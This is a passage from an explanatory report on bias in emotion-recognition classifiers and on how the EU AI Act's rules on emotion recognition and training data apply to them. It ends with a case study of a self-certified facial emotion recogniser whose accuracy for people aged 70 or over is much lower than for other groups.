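A mood tag is evidence of what someone felt, but it can be wrong. People may choose a tag as a joke, pick the one they want others to see, or misjudge their own mood. Li and colleagues found many posts that showed clear signs of emotion but that their writers had labelled neutral. They kept even doubtful labels, because nobody else can verify what a writer felt. Depression questionnaires have a similar problem, since answers can differ between cultures for reasons other than depression.

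Self-reports and outside judgements often disagree. In the customer-service chats studied in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), agreement between them was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021) showed Vent posts to five readers each. On average, fewer than two readers agreed on the most common specific emotion, while about three agreed on a broad category. This supports Smirnov and colleagues' decision to count only errors of sentiment.

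A tag may also leave out part of what the writer felt. In *Donate or Create?*, Bagdon, Combs and colleagues (2025) let people choose several emotions for their own recent posts. Most posts expressing anger, fear, disgust or surprise also received another emotion. Someone starting a new job, for example, may be both excited and nervous. If men tend to tag such posts "Excited" and women tend to tag similar ones "Nervous", a classifier that labels all these posts negative will appear to make more errors on men.

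In other cases, the tag contains information that the text lacks. No reader could tell from "anyone up for a chat?" that the writer is lonely. If men write more posts like this, the service misses more lonely men, and a better classifier of single posts can't close that gap.

Wrong tags could produce a gap this large on their own only if they were common. Suppose a classifier that answers only "positive" or "negative" is right on 80% of posts by each gender, and every woman's tag is correct. About 13% of men's tags would need the wrong sentiment to produce a relative gap of 11%. A smaller difference in tagging could still explain part of the gap.

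Bagdon and colleagues also provide a counterexample. They collected posts from people in the UK and Ireland who labelled their own emotions, and tested three models that use text and images. With one model, the odds of a correct answer were nearly twice as high for men as for women. The odds were also higher for men with the other two, but not significantly so at the 5% level. The test used only about 270 posts and adjusted for many differences between them, including how clearly the writers thought their text conveyed the emotion. If men's posts are harder to read because they are less explicit, this adjustment would remove that disadvantage.

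TalkLife's users are also not typical, because they chose to join a network for sharing feelings. The men who join may be less typical of men than the women are of women. The gap could reverse on a work forum or in private messages. All the posts are also in English.

### A design that could separate the explanations

Researchers could collect both self-reports and raters' labels for the same posts. Women and men would write about similar events, report every emotion they felt and how strongly, and answer again the next day. Several raters would then label each post without knowing who wrote it. The researchers should keep each rater's answer, because *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that merging answers into one label removes most of the patterns in how raters disagree.

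Researchers could then train two identical models on the same posts, one with the writers' labels and one with the raters', and test both on new people's posts against both kinds of label. If rater errors cause the gap, the model trained on the writers' labels should have a much smaller gap when tested against the writers' labels. If men's posts contain less information, both models and the human raters should do worse on men, and the gap should narrow among equally explicit posts. If men's own labels are less reliable, their two answers should disagree more often than women's, and the gap should narrow among people whose answers agree. A consistent difference in how women and men use a word such as "furious" would remain even among those people, so researchers would also need to have both groups label the same descriptions of events.

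Researchers could test for stereotypes by showing some raters a post under a woman's name and others the same post under a man's. Any systematic difference in the labels would come from the raters, because the text is identical.

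## What European law requires of training and test data

Researchers can choose whether to test for gaps like these, but companies that sell emotion recognition in the European Union will soon have less choice. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, bans emotion recognition at work and in education and treats other uses as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, will have to examine their data for bias. Lawmakers have postponed that duty until at least December 2027.

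### Which systems count as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. This covers faces and voices but not written text, so the classifiers that Smirnov and colleagues tested on TalkLife posts fall outside the definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers automatic transcripts of speech, which give the best models on E-DAIC most of their accuracy.

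Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count as emotions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude counting how often newsreaders smile from emotion recognition, but include a smartwatch that infers its wearer's sadness, even if only the wearer sees the result. By the same logic, software that marks facial action units is outside the definition until someone uses its output to infer a feeling.

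Lawyers disagree about whether data must be able to identify someone to count as "biometric" under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data are biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The Commission holds that the AI Act has no such condition, but the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that the Act's preamble ties the term to the GDPR's concept. If the GDPR's condition applies, many emotion recognisers would fall outside the rules because they don't identify anyone.

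### The ban at work and in education

Since February 2025, companies may not sell or use AI that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces or educational institutions. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

In guidelines from the same month, the European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly enough to include job applicants and the self-employed. A call centre may use voice recognition to track its customers' anger but not its employees'. The sentiment scores that Pannini and Benassi found in UK call centres would therefore be illegal in the EU if the software inferred workers' emotions from their voices, but perhaps not if it analysed only their words.

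The Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an autistic employee, or to detect dangerous levels of stress in someone who handles hazardous chemicals, but not to monitor general wellbeing. The Commission says that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work, for example, remains illegal.

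### Where depression detection belongs

That example makes sense only if detecting depression counts as inferring an emotion. But in its 2026 draft, the European Commission says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Commission's guidelines don't distinguish mood from emotion, which leaves the status of mood detection uncertain.

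Outside work and education, the answer may make little difference, because the Act's high-risk list also includes software that uses biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics such as health. The Commission's example is a system that detects early signs of disease from the way patients walk. A model that uses people's voices to label them as depressed fits the same description.

AI can also be classed as high-risk through medical-device law. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) states that this applies when a system both is a medical device or a safety component and must be assessed by an outside body. According to the trade guide MedDeviceGuide, this covers devices in class IIa and above, but generally not class I devices that manufacturers certify themselves. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems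 under the AI Act* that the AI Act's duties then apply in addition to the medical-device rules. A depression model that uses only transcripts could therefore be high-risk even though it uses no biometric data.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 of the Act covers training, validation and test data. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers must:

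- state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent;
- examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination;
- take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases;
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to fill them.

The first duty could matter a great deal for emotion data, because a provider that trains on raters' labels assumes the raters judge women's and men's feelings equally well.

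The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must suit the groups of people the system is meant to be used on, and the place and setting of use. A company supplying a German clinic would therefore need a good reason to rely only on American interviews with an animated character.

Some summaries make the law sound stricter than it is. The Commission's non-binding summary on the same page leaves out "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". The appliedAI Institute's *Data Governance* guide describes the required data as "free from bias", a phrase that does not appear in Article 10. A biased dataset can in principle comply if the provider has examined the bias and taken appropriate measures against it.

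**The law does not require matched splits.** Article 10 allows providers to meet the standard through a combination of datasets instead of in each one. Read literally, this means a test set with no older people could pass if the training set had enough of them, though the provider would struggle to show that it had looked for bias against them.

Under the law, whether a dataset is adequate depends on who will use the system or be judged by it, so groups need not be equal in size. About 1% of AffectNet's images show people aged 70 or over, which might be enough for a system used in a teenagers' game but would hardly be enough for one used in a care home.

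It is less clear how Article 10 applies to balancing labels within groups. Balancing removes group membership as a shortcut for predicting the label, but it makes the data less representative, and Article 10 doesn't rank one aim above the other. A provider could serve both aims by training on equal numbers of examples for each combination of group and label, and testing on a representative sample.

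Article 10 does not require equal performance either. It sets no maximum gap between groups and names no fairness measure, although a large gap could still break separate laws against discrimination. Other parts of the Act require a provider's technical documentation to cover accuracy for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used, and its instructions to include these results where appropriate. Providers must therefore look for bias, act on it and document the results, which is more than most of the dataset papers discussed here have done.

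### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A provider can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. The GDPR places extra restrictions on the use of sensitive data, which include ethnic origin and health but not age or gender. Providers can therefore check for gaps by age and gender under the ordinary data protection rules.

Article 4a replaced Article 10(5) as the rule on the sensitive categories of data in July 2026. It lets providers of high-risk systems use such data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Providers must secure the data, record why they needed them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. These safeguards protect the people in the data, but they may make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat a test, or for the provider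 to repeat it on the next version of the model.

Article 4a also gives this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to developers of other AI, but it does not require them to look for bias.

The Act bans systems that infer individuals' race from biometric data. The European Commission explains that the ban doesn't cover labelling datasets that a developer acquired lawfully. Developers could therefore still use tools such as FairFace to label photographs by race, provided the photographs were lawful to collect.

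### When the rules apply

The data duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This was the position in December 2026:

| System | Status | Data duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Voice software that tracks employees' anger | Illegal since February 2025 | – |
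| The same software used on customers | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Voice-based depression model that is not a medical device | Probably high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Depression-screening device that needs outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |

A voice-based screening device could belong in both of the last two rows. Under the new regulation, its provider must follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. The regulation lists the two starting dates separately and doesn't specify which one applies, so it is safer to assume the earlier date.

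Many systems may never have to comply, because the duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. A company could launch an emotion recogniser in November 2027 and keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

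### Standards that are still missing

Article 10 leaves words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" for technical standards to define. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the law. Davenport (2025), convenor of the group writing the standards, described the drafts in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. In June 2025, the section on measures of bias carried the note "help welcomed", so the choice between, for example, statistical parity and equal opportunity was still open.

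The group decided not to standardise the rules on sensitive data, partly because none of its members knew how to define "strictly necessary". Another draft section covered the "semantic independence" of test data. If this includes keeping each person's data in only one set, speaker-independent splits could become expected rather than just good practice.

### A facial emotion recogniser that certified itself

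*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026) shows what a developer can do in the meantime. The researchers used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from a German research organisation, to assess software for an art installation in which a film's plot changes with visitors' facial expressions.

The researchers first rebuilt the original model, a small neural network trained to recognise anger, fear, calm and surprise. Its 20,940 images had no demographic information, so *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* had to use software to estimate each person's age, gender and race before assessing fairness. The estimates showed that white people were heavily overrepresented and that ages were concentrated in the middle groups.

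The model was right 53.88% of the time, but its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it assigned all four emotions equal probability. The researchers then changed almost everything at once. They added photographs from RAF-DB, halved the number of calm faces, simulated poor lighting and head coverings, gave rarer emotions more weight, and enlarged the network from about 1,700 adjustable values to more than 300,000. They did not weight the images by age, gender or race.

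| Group | Accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 68.19% |
| Women | 69.78% |
| Men | 66.22% |
| White | nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African American | 62% |
| Under 70 | above 68% in each age band |
| 70 or over | 45.61% |

The gap of more than 22 points for older people is unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest group that could produce a score of 45.61% is 57 images, with 26 correct. If those images are independent, the 95% interval runs from 33% to 58%, which is still well below the scores for the other age groups. Errors in the estimated ages could mean the true gap is even larger.

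The study nevertheless concludes that the demographic gaps are acceptable "across all tested categories" and that the system meets the catalogue's criteria for fairness. The researchers could not find more training images of people over 70, and argue that older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that a developer would have to fix the problem before certifying the system for other uses.

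The certification showed that the researchers had looked for bias, documented it and found a serious weakness that the overall score hid. The study gives no results by group for the original model, so the certification does not show that the changes made the system fairer. The overall improvement is also uncertain, because the new images changed the test set as well as the training set. Average confidence rose to 78.7%, which the study presents as greater reliability, but that is 10 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy. If both figures come from the same images, the model went from underconfident to overconfident.

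The researchers assessed their own work on two of the catalogue's six dimensions and state that the result does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The catalogue is not an official European standard, and completing it does not replace the legal assessment procedure.

The treatment of older visitors also shows a weakness in Article 10. A provider defines its system's intended purpose, and the data need to represent only the people that purpose covers. A company with too few older faces in its data could collect more, or it could declare that its product is not meant for older people, even though an installation open to the public will still have visitors over 70.
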